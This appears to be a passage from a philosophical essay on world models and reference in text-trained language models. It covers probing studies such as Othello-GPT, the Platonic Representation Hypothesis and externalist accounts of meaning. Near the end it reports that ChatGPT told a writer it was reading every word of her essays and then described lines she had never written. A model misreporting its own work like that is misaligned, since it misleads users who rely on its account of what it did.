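In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a language model called Othello-GPT on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs all over the board. The training text listed only the names of the squares that the players chose, in order. It didn't include the rules, show the board or state that C4 is next to C5.

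The model's top-ranked move was illegal 93% of the time before training, and 0.01% of the time after training on 20 million games of random legal moves. Memorising games can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

To find out whether the model kept track of the board, they recorded the 512 numbers in one of its eight layers after a move, together with the true state of every square (black, white or empty). They trained a probe on 80% of these records to predict the squares from the numbers, and tested it on the rest. A linear probe, which can only multiply the numbers by weights and add them up, got at least 20% of the squares wrong. A slightly more complex probe got as few as 1.7% wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained copy of the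 model with random parameters, so the probe couldn't simply have worked out the board by itself from traces of the moves.

A model may not use the information a probe can read, so Li and colleagues then changed the model's record of the board to see whether its predictions changed too. They picked a square in a game in progress, for example one with a white disc, and adjusted the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) in small steps until the probe classified the disc as black. They repeated this in the later layers, because the model could otherwise restore the original colour from the earlier moves. Then they compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move it predicted and each legal move it missed. The model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if the change had made no difference. In another thousand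 cases, they used positions that no legal game could produce, and the average was 0.06 instead of 2.59. The model can't have copied the right moves for those positions from games in its training text.

The poor results of the linear probes turned out to depend on the labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labeled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white, and linear probes then worked very well. This makes sense because the model predicts both players' moves, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once the discs are labeled "mine" and "theirs". In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different kinds on Othello moves and report that all of them learned the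 layout of the board, with very similar internal features.

Othello-GPT therefore meets all three conditions for a world model. Its states correspond to board positions, they change as the board changes, and the model uses them to predict. It learned this from sequences of symbols alone. But the board has only 64 squares, and 20 million games are a lot of text about such a small world. Newman's problem also arises again, because nothing in the states makes them about discs on a board rather than something else that changes in the same pattern.

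### Robots, cities and dates

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) used text a little closer to ordinary language. They trained a model on short programs that steer a robot around a grid with instructions such as "move" and "turn left". Each program came with examples of the grid before and after it ran, but the text never showed the stages in between. By the end of training, about 92% of the programs the model wrote for new tasks were correct. A probe could also recover details of the intermediate stages from the model's activations, such as which way the robot was facing halfway through.

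Jin and Rinard tested whether the probe was working out the robot's direction itself from a record of the instructions. They swapped the instructions' meanings, so that an instruction to turn left might now mean turning right, and trained a new probe on the same activations to recover where the robot would be facing under the swapped meanings. If the first probe had been working out the direction itself, the new one should have done as well, but it did much worse. This suggests that the activations already contained the results of applying the original meanings. Bender and Koller could still reply that the grids resemble unit tests, which they accept as partial grounding, so this model learned from more than form.

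The same methods work on models trained on ordinary writing, though the results are harder to interpret. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) gave the names of thousands of places to Llama-2, a family of text-trained models, and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. They did the same for dates, such as the years in which historical figures died. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe accounts for, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always guesses the average. For places around the world, the probe on the largest model reached 0.91.

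Part of that score comes from spelling. A town whose name ends in "-abad" is probably in Asia, and nobody needs a map to guess that. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well a program could predict the coordinates from nothing but short runs of letters in the names, and got an R² of 0.61 for places around the world. Garg treats this as a floor and asks how much of the distance from the floor to a perfect score the probe covers:

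(probe score − floor) / (1 − floor) = (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) ≈ 0.77.

Across the published probes for the world and the United States, the share ranges from 63% to 77%, so most of the result remains. That isn't true for places within New York City, where the floor is 0.33 and the published scores are 0.22 for the smallest model and 0.36 for the largest. Borough names and street numbers could account for all of that, so the scores don't show that Llama-2 has a map of the city's streets.

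Garg applies the same correction to Othello-GPT. Recording who placed each disc and ignoring later colour changes would get 80% of the squares right. A linear probe for black and white gets only 74%, so it adds nothing to this baseline. Garg's more complex probes for black and white close 45% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. A linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" gets 99% of the squares right, closing more than 90% of the gap.

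Garg also re-examines a result from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. Probes trained on comparisons between numbers also classified 97% of statements about Spanish–English translations correctly, while a program that used only the wording did no better than chance. The probes were therefore not just picking up telltale words. As with the cities, though, the scores alone don't show that the model uses the information.

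### Accurate predictions from an incoherent map

A model can predict well and still have a poor world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. Nearly 100% of the turns the models proposed were legal. The researchers then tested whether the models allowed the same onward journeys after two routes that ended at the same junction, and different sets of onward journeys after routes that ended at different junctions. The models often failed these tests. The map the researchers reconstructed from the models' directions included streets that don't exist and would be physically impossible. The models also performed badly when forced to take detours.

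The kind of training text seems to matter. Vafa and colleagues ran similar checks on Othello models, and one trained on random legal games passed almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games did badly. This may be because strong players visit a narrower range of positions, but the championship set was also far smaller, at about 140,000 games. Ordinary writing is probably more like the championship games, since people mostly describe situations that actually come up, so a model trained on it could be reliable in common situations and incoherent in unusual ones.

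Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' positions accurately. They then trained it briefly on a related task, predicting the force on a planet. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need few examples to get the forces right, but this one got them wrong. When the researchers fitted a formula to its predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity that changed depending on which solar systems they sampled.

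Neither study refutes premise 4, because that premise assumes equal outputs for every possible prompt. A model that met this condition would handle detours as the locked-in person does. It would also draw the same lessons from new examples given as text in the conversation, which is the only way examples could reach the person. But the studies do count against inferring that a model meets this condition because its answers to many ordinary questions have matched the person's.

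### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

All these models learned from sequences of symbols. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks with different training data and tasks, including those trained on photographs and those trained on text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If the senses give a learner something quite different, a model trained on photographs should instead organise things differently from one trained on text. The hypothesis is named after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of real objects. On this view, a photograph of an event and a sentence about it are two shadows of the same thing.

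To measure how alike a vision model and a language model are, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. The vision model turns each picture into a vector, and the language model turns each caption into one. For each picture, they listed the ten other pictures whose vectors were closest to it. For its caption, they listed the ten closest captions. The score for that item is the share of the ten that appear on both lists, and the alignment of the two models is the average:

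alignment = (1/n) × Σ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k,

where n is the number of items, k is the number of neighbours, and A(i) and B(i) are the lists for item i. If a picture of an owl and its caption have four of their ten neighbours in common, that item scores 0.4. Two unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01.

The highest alignment between a language model and a vision model was 0.16. That is about sixteen times what chance would give, but the two lists still share fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the gap is noise or a real difference. The hypothesis rests mainly on a trend, not the size of the score: language models that were better at predicting text tended to align more with the vision models.

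"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why models' representations might converge. First, the more tasks a model has to do, the fewer representations work well for all of them, so models that do more have fewer ways to differ. Second, larger models may be more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Third, training may favour simple solutions over complicated ones that fit the data equally well.

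For an idealised world, Huh and colleagues give a mathematical argument too. Some training methods give similar vectors to things that occur together and dissimilar vectors to things that don't. With enough data, the similarity of the vectors for a and b then approaches a constant plus the pair's pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = ln [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ],

where P(a, b) is the probability of finding a and b close together. Suppose snow appears in 2% of scenes and pine trees in 5%. If they had nothing to do with each other, they would appear together in 0.1% of scenes. If they actually do so in 0.8%, their PMI is ln 8, or about 2.1. Now suppose that every event produces exactly one picture and one phrase, and that no two events share either. The pictures of snow and pines then occur together exactly as often as the phrases do. Their PMI is the same, so a model trained on the pictures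 and a model trained on the phrases end up with the same similarities.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures and phrases don't correspond one to one. Words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that in such cases two models will align only to the extent that their inputs share information. Consistent with this, longer and more detailed captions gave higher alignment in their test. Their argument also covers only a particular family of training methods, which excludes ordinary next-token prediction.

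### Agreement about categories, disagreement about details

A vision model and a language model can agree easily when the collection has only about a thousand pictures. If it contains only a few cars, both models will probably list those cars as one another's neighbours, because nothing closer is available. In a much larger collection, their lists might both be reasonable but no longer match. The vision model might group cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model groups cars whose captions name the same make.

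*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the alignment between a language model and a vision model, measured by comparing each item's ten nearest neighbours, fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. The lower score is still far above chance, but it means that fewer than one neighbour in a hundred matched. The size of the collection doesn't explain the drop by itself, because two language models, or two vision models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, the text–image score stayed stable as the collection grew. The language and vision models therefore agree on roughly which hundredth of the collection an item belongs with, but not on which items are closest to it.

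Koepke and colleagues tested whether language and vision models differ because captions leave out too much, using captions of up to 500 words. They ranked all pairs of pictures by distance in each model and compared the rankings. Agreement between language and vision models stopped improving once the captions were 100 to 250 words long, and reached only 51–58% of the level that vision models reached with one another. The researchers conclude that text and image models have different but overlapping *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the worlds that different kinds of creatures perceive.

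Other studies disagree on whether vision and language models share fine distinctions. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) reports that alignment statistics separated correct picture–caption pairs from obviously wrong ones, but not from those that were wrong only in fine details. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) allows for several captions per picture and several pictures per caption, and concludes that the models share even subtle distinctions that people make.

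Researchers also disagree about whether better language models still align more closely with vision. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, measuring ability with tests of knowledge and reasoning, and found that recent models no longer follow the earlier trend. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute much of this to the noisy Wikipedia captions. With careful descriptions written by people, they found a correlation of 0.66 between a language model's score on a general knowledge test and its alignment with vision, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. Scores on a mathematics test showed no significant correlation with alignment, which is plausible if the knowledge that language and vision models share is about ordinary things.

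Better captions also raised the alignment, to above 0.3. That was higher than for two well-known systems trained on pictures and captions together, but well below the score for two models of the same kind. Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 items and ten neighbours, however, so their result measures coarse agreement and doesn't answer the objection about fine detail.

| Comparison, with ten neighbours | Items | Alignment |
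|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1,024 | 0.01 |
| Text and image models, highest score (Huh and colleagues) | 1,024 | 0.16 |
| Text and image models (Koepke and colleagues) | 1,024 | 0.135 |
| Text and image models (Koepke and colleagues) | 15 million | 0.008 |
| Text and image models, better captions (Herbst and colleagues) | 1,024 | Above 0.3 |
| Two models of the same kind (Herbst and colleagues) | 1,024 | About 0.5 |

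### Neighbours without distances

The choice of measure matters as much as the sample size. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) describe two ways large models can look alike by accident. Some measures give higher scores when the vectors have more dimensions, even if the models have nothing in common. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. If one model has 24 layers and the other has 32, that gives 768 chances to get a high score by luck.

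To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched their pictures, repeated the comparison many times, and counted only agreement that exceeded nearly all of the shuffled results. They applied this to 204 pairs of models. On a common measure of the overall pattern of similarities, the correlation between a language model's ability and its alignment with vision fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On the nearest-neighbour measure it stayed near 0.85, but the models didn't agree on how far away the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge only on which things are near each other.

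*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this restriction to close neighbours is too narrow. For each model, the paper finds the set of links with the smallest total length that joins all the items into a single network, then counts how many links two models' networks share. This count reflects the structure of the whole collection, and by this measure too, more capable models agree more, even after the correction. But when the shared links must also have similar lengths, agreement drops and the trend flattens. On this evidence, the models agree about which items are related, both nearby and across the collection, but much less about the distances between them.

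Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reach a similar conclusion by ranking standards of agreement from weak to strong. They argue that the original hypothesis claims the strongest kind of agreement, while overlap between neighbours is evidence for one of the weakest. The "same geometry" standard for world models requires more than this overlap, and current text and image models meet it only roughly.

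### Translating between models without a dictionary

Two text models can match much more closely. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated between the vectors of different text models without ever giving the translator both models' vectors for the same passage. They trained it to turn one model's vectors into ones that another program couldn't distinguish from the second model's, and to roughly recover the originals when it translated them back. In the best cases, the translated vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the correct ones, where 1 means they point in the same direction. For some pairs of models, the translator matched more than 8,000 shuffled vectors to the right passages without an error.

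This is good evidence that the structure models learn from thousands of passages is irregular enough to have a single best match, unlike a row of four colours, which looks much the same from either end. Because both sides of the translation are text, the result shows that different models can learn nearly the same structure from text, but not that a learner with eyes would learn it too. Koepke and colleagues discuss this work together with similar attempts to match images and text, and say that such results come from restricted settings and don't carry over to large collections of real images and text.

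### Asking a text model to see or hear

How closely a text model aligns with the senses also depends on the prompt. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave captions to Qwen3, a family of models they describe as trained only on text. They asked the model to imagine seeing the scene, to imagine hearing it, or neither, and let it write about 100 words. They then averaged the model's activations over what it wrote and checked whether the items closest together in these averages were also closest together in a vision model and an audio model.

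Instructing the text model to see made its neighbours more like the vision model's and less like the audio model's. Instructing it to hear had the opposite effect. For example, one caption was "Nasi goreng Pattaya", the name of a dish. Without an instruction, the model wrote about where the dish comes from, and the caption's neighbours included a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. When instructed to see, it wrote about fried rice, omelette and sauce, and the neighbours were other foods.

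Wang and colleagues also checked what produced the effect. Alignment fell when they rewrote the model's text without sensory words. It also fell when they added random visual words to the captions, so the descriptions had to suit the scene. The instruction had no such benefit when the model read the caption without writing anything. The effect was stronger in larger models. In a separate test, a model answered questions about pictures from captions alone, and an instruction to imagine seeing raised its accuracy from 64.8% to 67.1%.

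The model doesn't need a mental picture to do this. It has learned from text what fried rice looks like, and when it writes that knowledge out, its activations group dishes together. The locked-in person might group them the same way by remembering meals they have seen. Still, the experiment suggests that measurements from a single reading of a caption underestimate what a text-trained model has learned about appearances and sounds, and the main alignment studies rely on single readings.

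### Text written by people who can see

Even the coarse agreement may simply reflect how the text was produced. Sighted people wrote many of these captions to describe the pictures, and most of a language model's training text comes from people who could see and hear. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that text can be derived from pictures or other measurements rather than directly from the world. If most text is, agreement between text and image models is weaker evidence that they found the structure of reality independently, because models that draw on the same source can agree even where it is wrong. Koepke and colleagues similarly say that overlapping internet data would lead us to expect agreement on broad categories anyway.

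The shared source is less of a problem for the comparison of the three cases, which is about whether the model could have the same world model as a person, regardless of how it acquired it. If people's descriptions preserve some of the structure of what they saw, a learner can pick up that structure from the descriptions. But the shared source does undermine the argument from alignment scores that the senses are dispensable, because people had to use their senses to write the text.

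Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, accept that a model can learn this structure but think it still lacks the content people get through the senses. They compare a word to an index number in a codebook that a whole community shares. Text contains the numbers and the relations among them, so a model can learn which entries are similar and how they combine. On their view, the entries themselves are in people's heads and come from the senses. The alignment studies fit this account but can't confirm that the content is missing, because they compare only relations.

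The vision models are also a poor substitute for a person. DINOv2, which most of these studies use, learned from still images, while the embodied person and the locked-in person learned by moving around, handling things and seeing what happened. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly explored whether convergence extends to models that predict the results of actions. Until they do, even a perfect match between a text model and DINOv2 would show only that the text model resembles a model trained on still images.

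## Whether words learned only from text refer to things in the world

A model's internal states could match the world without being about it, just as a map of one town could happen to match another town. Many philosophers think that what a word refers to depends partly on where the word came from. If so, a text-trained model's words might refer to rivers and presidents because the people who wrote its training text had encountered rivers and presidents, or learned the words from others who had.

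### Twin Earth and chains of speakers

Externalism about reference is the view that facts outside a speaker's mind help determine what the speaker's words refer to. The best-known argument for it is a thought experiment that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1975. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition, which he abbreviated to XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, a speaker on Earth and her double on Twin Earth could have held the same beliefs about what they called "water", such as that it falls as rain and quenches thirst. Putnam judged that the Earth speaker's word nevertheless referred to H₂O and her double's to XYZ. Since their beliefs were the same, the difference must come from the liquids around them.

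Saul Kripke gave a similar account of names. Someone names a baby, and other people pick up the name and pass it on. A speaker centuries later refers to that person because a chain of speakers leads back to the naming, even if the speaker knows little about the person. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, an essay in the online journal nonsite, repeats Kripke's point that people can refer to Einstein even if their only belief about him is the false one that he invented the atomic bomb. The essay adds the case of someone who overhears a conversation about Botticelli and thinks Botticelli is a kind of pasta, but can still report correctly that the others were talking about Botticelli.

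Kripke thought that people who pick up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from, a condition that matters a great deal for language models. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition, so when they use the name for their pet, it refers to the aardvark.

Tyler Burge extended externalism well beyond names and chemical kinds. He imagined a patient who tells a doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so the patient doesn't fully understand the word. The doctor will still take him to be saying something false about arthritis, not something true about another ailment, and the patient will normally accept the correction. The patient relies on people who know the word better to settle what it means, which philosophers call deference. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought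 Require Sensory Grounding?*, considers it plausible that people can acquire any concept this way, even the concept *two*.

### How much people refer to through testimony

People talk mostly about things they have never perceived. Nobody alive has met Cicero, and few people have been to Ulaanbaatar, yet anyone who has read about them can ask when Cicero died or how cold Ulaanbaatar gets. The chain of people who passed down Cicero's name runs largely through manuscripts and printed books, so writing can carry reference as well as speech can.

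The locked-in person depends on writing to learn about anything that has happened since the stroke. Suppose the country elects a president whom the person had never heard of, and a relative sends the news as text. If the person asks how old the new president is, the question is about that president. Denying this would mean that the person can follow news only about people they already knew of.

A person can therefore learn a word from text alone and use it to refer, at least if they already have other words that refer. The locked-in person learned what a president is before the stroke. Harnad would say that the president's name refers because it is connected to this older vocabulary, which is grounded in the senses. On Kripke's account, the name depends much less on other words, because it would refer to the president even if everything the person believed about the president were wrong.

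### The argument from a word's history

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply externalism to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They imagine Luke, who reads an article that contains only the sentence that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. He then repeats it. The sentence is false, since Gödel proved this, but Luke has said something false about Peano, whom he knows only from that one sentence. Their argument has roughly these steps:

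1. People can refer to something without having encountered it, being able to recognise it or having true beliefs about it.
2. What makes their word refer is its "natural history", the causal and historical links between a community's use of the word and the thing.
3. The training text of a language model consists of words that have such histories.
4. A model that learns from this text can inherit the histories by becoming part of the community that uses the words.
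5. So the model's words can refer.

This is a reply to Bender and Koller's claim that nobody can get meaning from form alone. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two people, A and B, and receives only their signals. But A and B sent those signals to talk about actual coconuts, and that is a fact about the signals even if the octopus can't detect it.

Luke's case makes the first premise hard to deny, and the third is true of ordinary training text. Internalists reject the second, because they think a word gets its meaning from the mind of the person who uses it. Baggio and Murphy defend an internalist view in *On the referential capacity of language models*, their reply to Mandelkern and Linzen. Externalists disagree about whether a word's history is enough by itself for the word to refer, and whether a model can inherit that history. Mandelkern and Linzen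 allow that joining a community may require an intention to belong to it, though they think this intention would have to be very slight, since most people couldn't describe it. They see no clear argument for or against models having such an intention.

Steffen Koch's *Babbling stochastic parrots?* makes a narrower argument about names and suggests ways to extend it to words for natural and social kinds. According to Green's reply, *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Koch rejects a demanding reading of Kripke's condition, on which speakers must explicitly intend to use a name exactly as the person they heard it from did. The weaker reading requires only that speakers have no intention of using the name differently, so a system without any intentions meets it automatically.

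Green thinks the weaker reading requires too little. If someone mentioned Barack Obama several times and then told us she had not intended to refer to anyone, we would start to doubt that she was talking about the former president, even though she never intended to use the name differently. Green therefore proposes that speakers must intend to use a name as others do, but that this intention can be implicit, like the intentions that guide walking or eating. This proposal seems closer to what Kripke meant, and it makes Koch's argument harder to complete, because he would need to show that a model can have an implicit intention.

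### Identical thinkers on two planets

Chalmers applies the Twin Earth case to a being without senses. He starts with a "pure thinker", which can think but has never had senses or any other input. It could do arithmetic and form general hypotheses about what causes its thoughts, but it could not think about Barack Obama in the ordinary way, because nothing would connect it with him. At best, it could think about whoever has certain characteristics.

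Chalmers then lets the thinker exchange text. He argues that once it has received enough sentences such as "Obama is from Hawaii", it can use the name to think about Obama, much as people do after reading a newspaper article. The name reached the thinker partly because of Obama himself, so language provides a causal link to him. The thinker can also refer to things that other people point out. If someone in a room writes "That person is hungry", the thinker can write back about that person, though it cannot see anyone.

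Finally, Chalmers imagines two physically identical thinkers of this kind, one exchanging text with people on Earth and the other with people on Twin Earth. They receive and produce the same sentences containing "water", but the first refers to H₂O and the second to XYZ. He concludes that if language models can refer at all, there is no obvious reason why their reference couldn't depend on their surroundings in the same way. He doesn't claim that they can think.

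The example is a problem for the argument that the model's representations mean the same as the locked-in person's. Chalmers's two thinkers have the same internal structure and use it in the same way, but their words refer to different things because of where the words came from. If Chalmers is right, how someone acquired a representation can change its meaning, which contradicts the historical half of premise 6.

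A defender can make the narrower claim that words learned by different routes have the same reference if those routes lead back to the same thing. The locked-in person learned "water" by drinking and washing as well as by talking, and the model learned it from text, but both routes lead back to the same liquid. This would be enough for them to share the reference of "water", but not its whole content, because content also includes how a representation presents its object. Chalmers himself expects a thinker without senses to have only a partial grasp of words such as "red".

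### Water and oxygen

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's natural history doesn't generally explain what the word refers to. He relies on an account of explanation in which "Why did this happen?" always means "Why did this happen and not that?", and a good answer must cite a difference between the two. Suppose John developed paresis, a disease that arises only from untreated syphilis, while José and Maryan did not. If only John had untreated syphilis, that difference explains why he fell ill and they did not, even though most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis.

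The history of the word "water" on Earth is a good explanation of why it refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, because H₂O played a part in that history and XYZ didn't. But the history alone doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Oxygen played a part in it too, since every sample of H₂O that people named, drank or swam in contained oxygen.

An externalist might add that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who apply the word "water" to pure samples of H₂O but not to pure oxygen. Ostertag replies that chemists don't use the word uniformly. A chemist who asks for more warm water to heat a flask will accept ordinary water, while one running an experiment sensitive to isotopes (heavier or lighter forms of the same element) may mean something more exact. To say which of these uses count, the externalist would have to reintroduce the beliefs and the ability to tell substances apart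 that the argument was supposed to avoid.

Ostertag seems right that a causal history alone is too little to fix reference. But the problem is just as serious for human words, and nobody concludes that people fail to refer to water. Something about how people use the word "water" must settle that it applies to the liquid and not to one of its ingredients. Once they have settled this, it isn't obvious that every later user must settle it again. A child who learns the word "argon" from a book can ask about argon without being able to distinguish it from the other gases in air. We can therefore amend the second premise to say that a word refers because of its history and whatever its community did to single out one thing in that history.

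The harder question is what it takes to borrow a word that already refers. Ostertag accepts that nothing in principle stops a model's outputs from referring if models can intend to refer, or if reference doesn't require deferring to other people's usage. He has doubts about both possibilities.

### Does a model join the chain?

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a model never joins a chain of speakers. People who learn a name understand the sentences they learn it from as being about someone, while a model's training, according to the essay, uses the same sentences only as data about which words tend to follow which. The essay compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, where the count doesn't depend on what Kant was arguing.

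The comparison understates what prediction involves. Counting the word "and" in a book doesn't require attention to its subject, but Othello-GPT predicts moves by keeping track of the board. The essay also supports its description with ChatGPT's account of how it works. This is weak evidence because ChatGPT is repeating published descriptions, not examining itself, as stated in one of the quoted replies.

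The essay still concludes that ChatGPT's outputs can be true or false, because of what its designers intended. Its example is a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account and receive messages from the same bank. Each message that begins "Message for SAMUEL" refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either. The bank's general purposes and the form the customer filled in are enough to determine which one. In the same way, the essay argues, developers designed ChatGPT to use words as people use them in the training text, and they succeeded. An accidental duplicate of the program that nobody had trained on human writing would not state truths.

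Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, explain why appealing to designers' intentions works better for the bank's message than for a chatbot's sentences. The bank's programmers decided which piece of data should fill the gap after "Message for". But when a chatbot writes "those pieces" in a conversation about a user's essays, no engineer chose the phrase or decided that it should refer to those essays. The designers may intend the chatbot's words to have their usual meanings, but that general intention doesn't determine what "those pieces" refers to in a particular conversation.

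Perhaps the model only has to pass words along the chain, without being a member of it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that a text can have derivative reference if an appropriate causal chain connects it with an original text that referred. A program that predicts each word from the previous thousand will copy passages from its training data, and the copies keep their meaning. Even a program that picks single words at random, according to how common they are, can produce a "Shakespeare" that refers to the poet, because it takes the word from people who used it to refer to him. But when a model makes up a name for something new, there is no original text from which the name could derive its reference. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem.

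Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that copied words keep their meaning only if the way they are copied preserves it. They imagine a community that writes exactly the same texts as English speakers but means very different things by them. A model trained on this community's texts would have the same parameters and outputs as one trained on the English speakers' texts. They conclude that training is sensitive only to the statistical properties of texts, not to their meaning.

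Chalmers's two thinkers are in this position, but he draws the opposite conclusion, that the same internal states refer to different things in different communities. People's use of borrowed words can be equally insensitive to what the words refer to. If the article Luke read had come from a community that used "Peano" for someone else, he would have repeated the same sentence with the same thoughts. The objection does point to a real difference for words that people learn through the senses. If everyone had used "water" for sand, the locked-in person would have grown up associating the word with beaches and castles, and would answer questions differently today.

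### Whether a word needs an intention behind it

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main argument is that words have literal meaning on a particular occasion only if their user has suitable intentions, and that language models can't have such intentions. In their central example, Sita sees something stuck in a window and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the animal, while everyone else can see that it is sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita has said something false. If so, her word meant the animal, and her intention helped to determine this even though her listeners had every reason to think it meant the sports equipment.

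They extend the point from ambiguous words to all words. Any string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something has to connect the speaker to the conventions of one of them. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but can be about a car in British English, and the speaker's intention helps determine which English the sentence belongs to. The intention doesn't have to be conscious. If Sita's concept of the animal leads her to say "bat", that link between concept and speech is her intention.

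Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that language models have nothing like this:

- The software that cuts text into tokens aims at efficiency, so a token often isn't a unit of meaning.
- The model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether it stands for the animal or the equipment.
- Developers can train the same kind of network on proteins or brain scans, and nothing inside it registers which kind of data it is processing.
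- Training concerns only which token comes next, so any beliefs a model had would be about tokens.

The second reason is true only of the vector a model starts with for each word. As the model processes a text, it adds information from the preceding words to the vector for "bat", so the vector will usually differ between a passage about caves and one about cricket. The fourth reason conflicts with the experiments on small models. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that an implicit belief encodes information through internal units that correspond to things in some system and vary systematically with them. Othello-GPT's record of the board appears to fit that description, although the model was trained only to predict the next move.

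They could answer that the same units might equally well stand for something other than a board, since they hold that people could interpret any set of vectors in many ways. This is a fair reply, but it replaces the complaint that models lack states of the right form with a new one, that nothing makes those states about one thing rather than another. Externalists claim to answer this new complaint by looking at where the words came from.

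Stone and Stojnić dispute the first premise instead. They set out three claims that can't all be true: chatbots' words are meaningful, words are meaningful only if communicative intentions lie behind them, and chatbots have no such intentions. They see strong reasons to accept the third claim, and they reject the second. In their main example, Dr. X wants a nurse to give Mary her medication at 6 pm. He looks at his watch, which shows 4 pm, points at Room 9 and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the watch stopped an hour ago. The nurse gives Jane the medication at 7 pm and can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. The public meaning of the doctor's words differed from what he had in mind.

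Sita's case and Dr. X's are compatible. Sita's intention may decide which of two English words she used, while the conventions of English and the circumstances decide what else she said. Neither case settles whether words have meaning when there is no intention behind them. Dr. X intended to speak English and to tell the nurse something, and a defender of the first premise can say that his words had a public meaning only because he had these intentions. Stone and Stojnić think that meaning is "a low bar" and that social conventions and the ordinary mechanisms of producing language are enough to meet it.

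They also point out that people who criticise chatbots rely on the words having meaning. In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It told her it was reading every word, then described lines she had never written. Calling these claims false assumes that the sentences have their normal meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think readers instead give a chatbot's outputs an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced them, as we might when reading a sentence that an ant has accidentally traced in the sand. Guinzburg's complaint makes sense on either account, because the sentences are false on the meaning any reader would give them.

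### What the words mean and what the model represents

Green also thinks that a model's words have their usual meanings, but he considers Koch's appeal to Kripke needlessly controversial and too limited. A chain that leads back to a naming can't explain words such as "every" or "must", which don't name anything. Green relies instead on J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, which is the act of producing words with sensitivity to their grammar, with or without understanding them. Green could say "Mbwa anabweka", Swahili for "the dog barks", while knowing only that the first word is a noun and the second a verb, and "mbwa" would still refer to dogs. If dust happened to settle in the shape of the same letters, it would not form words. Language models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they produce real words with their normal meanings.

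This argument is simpler than Koch's, though it may still depend partly on history. Another language could have the same grammar as Swahili and use "mbwa" for cats, so presumably Green's sentence is Swahili because he got it from Swahili speakers or their writing.

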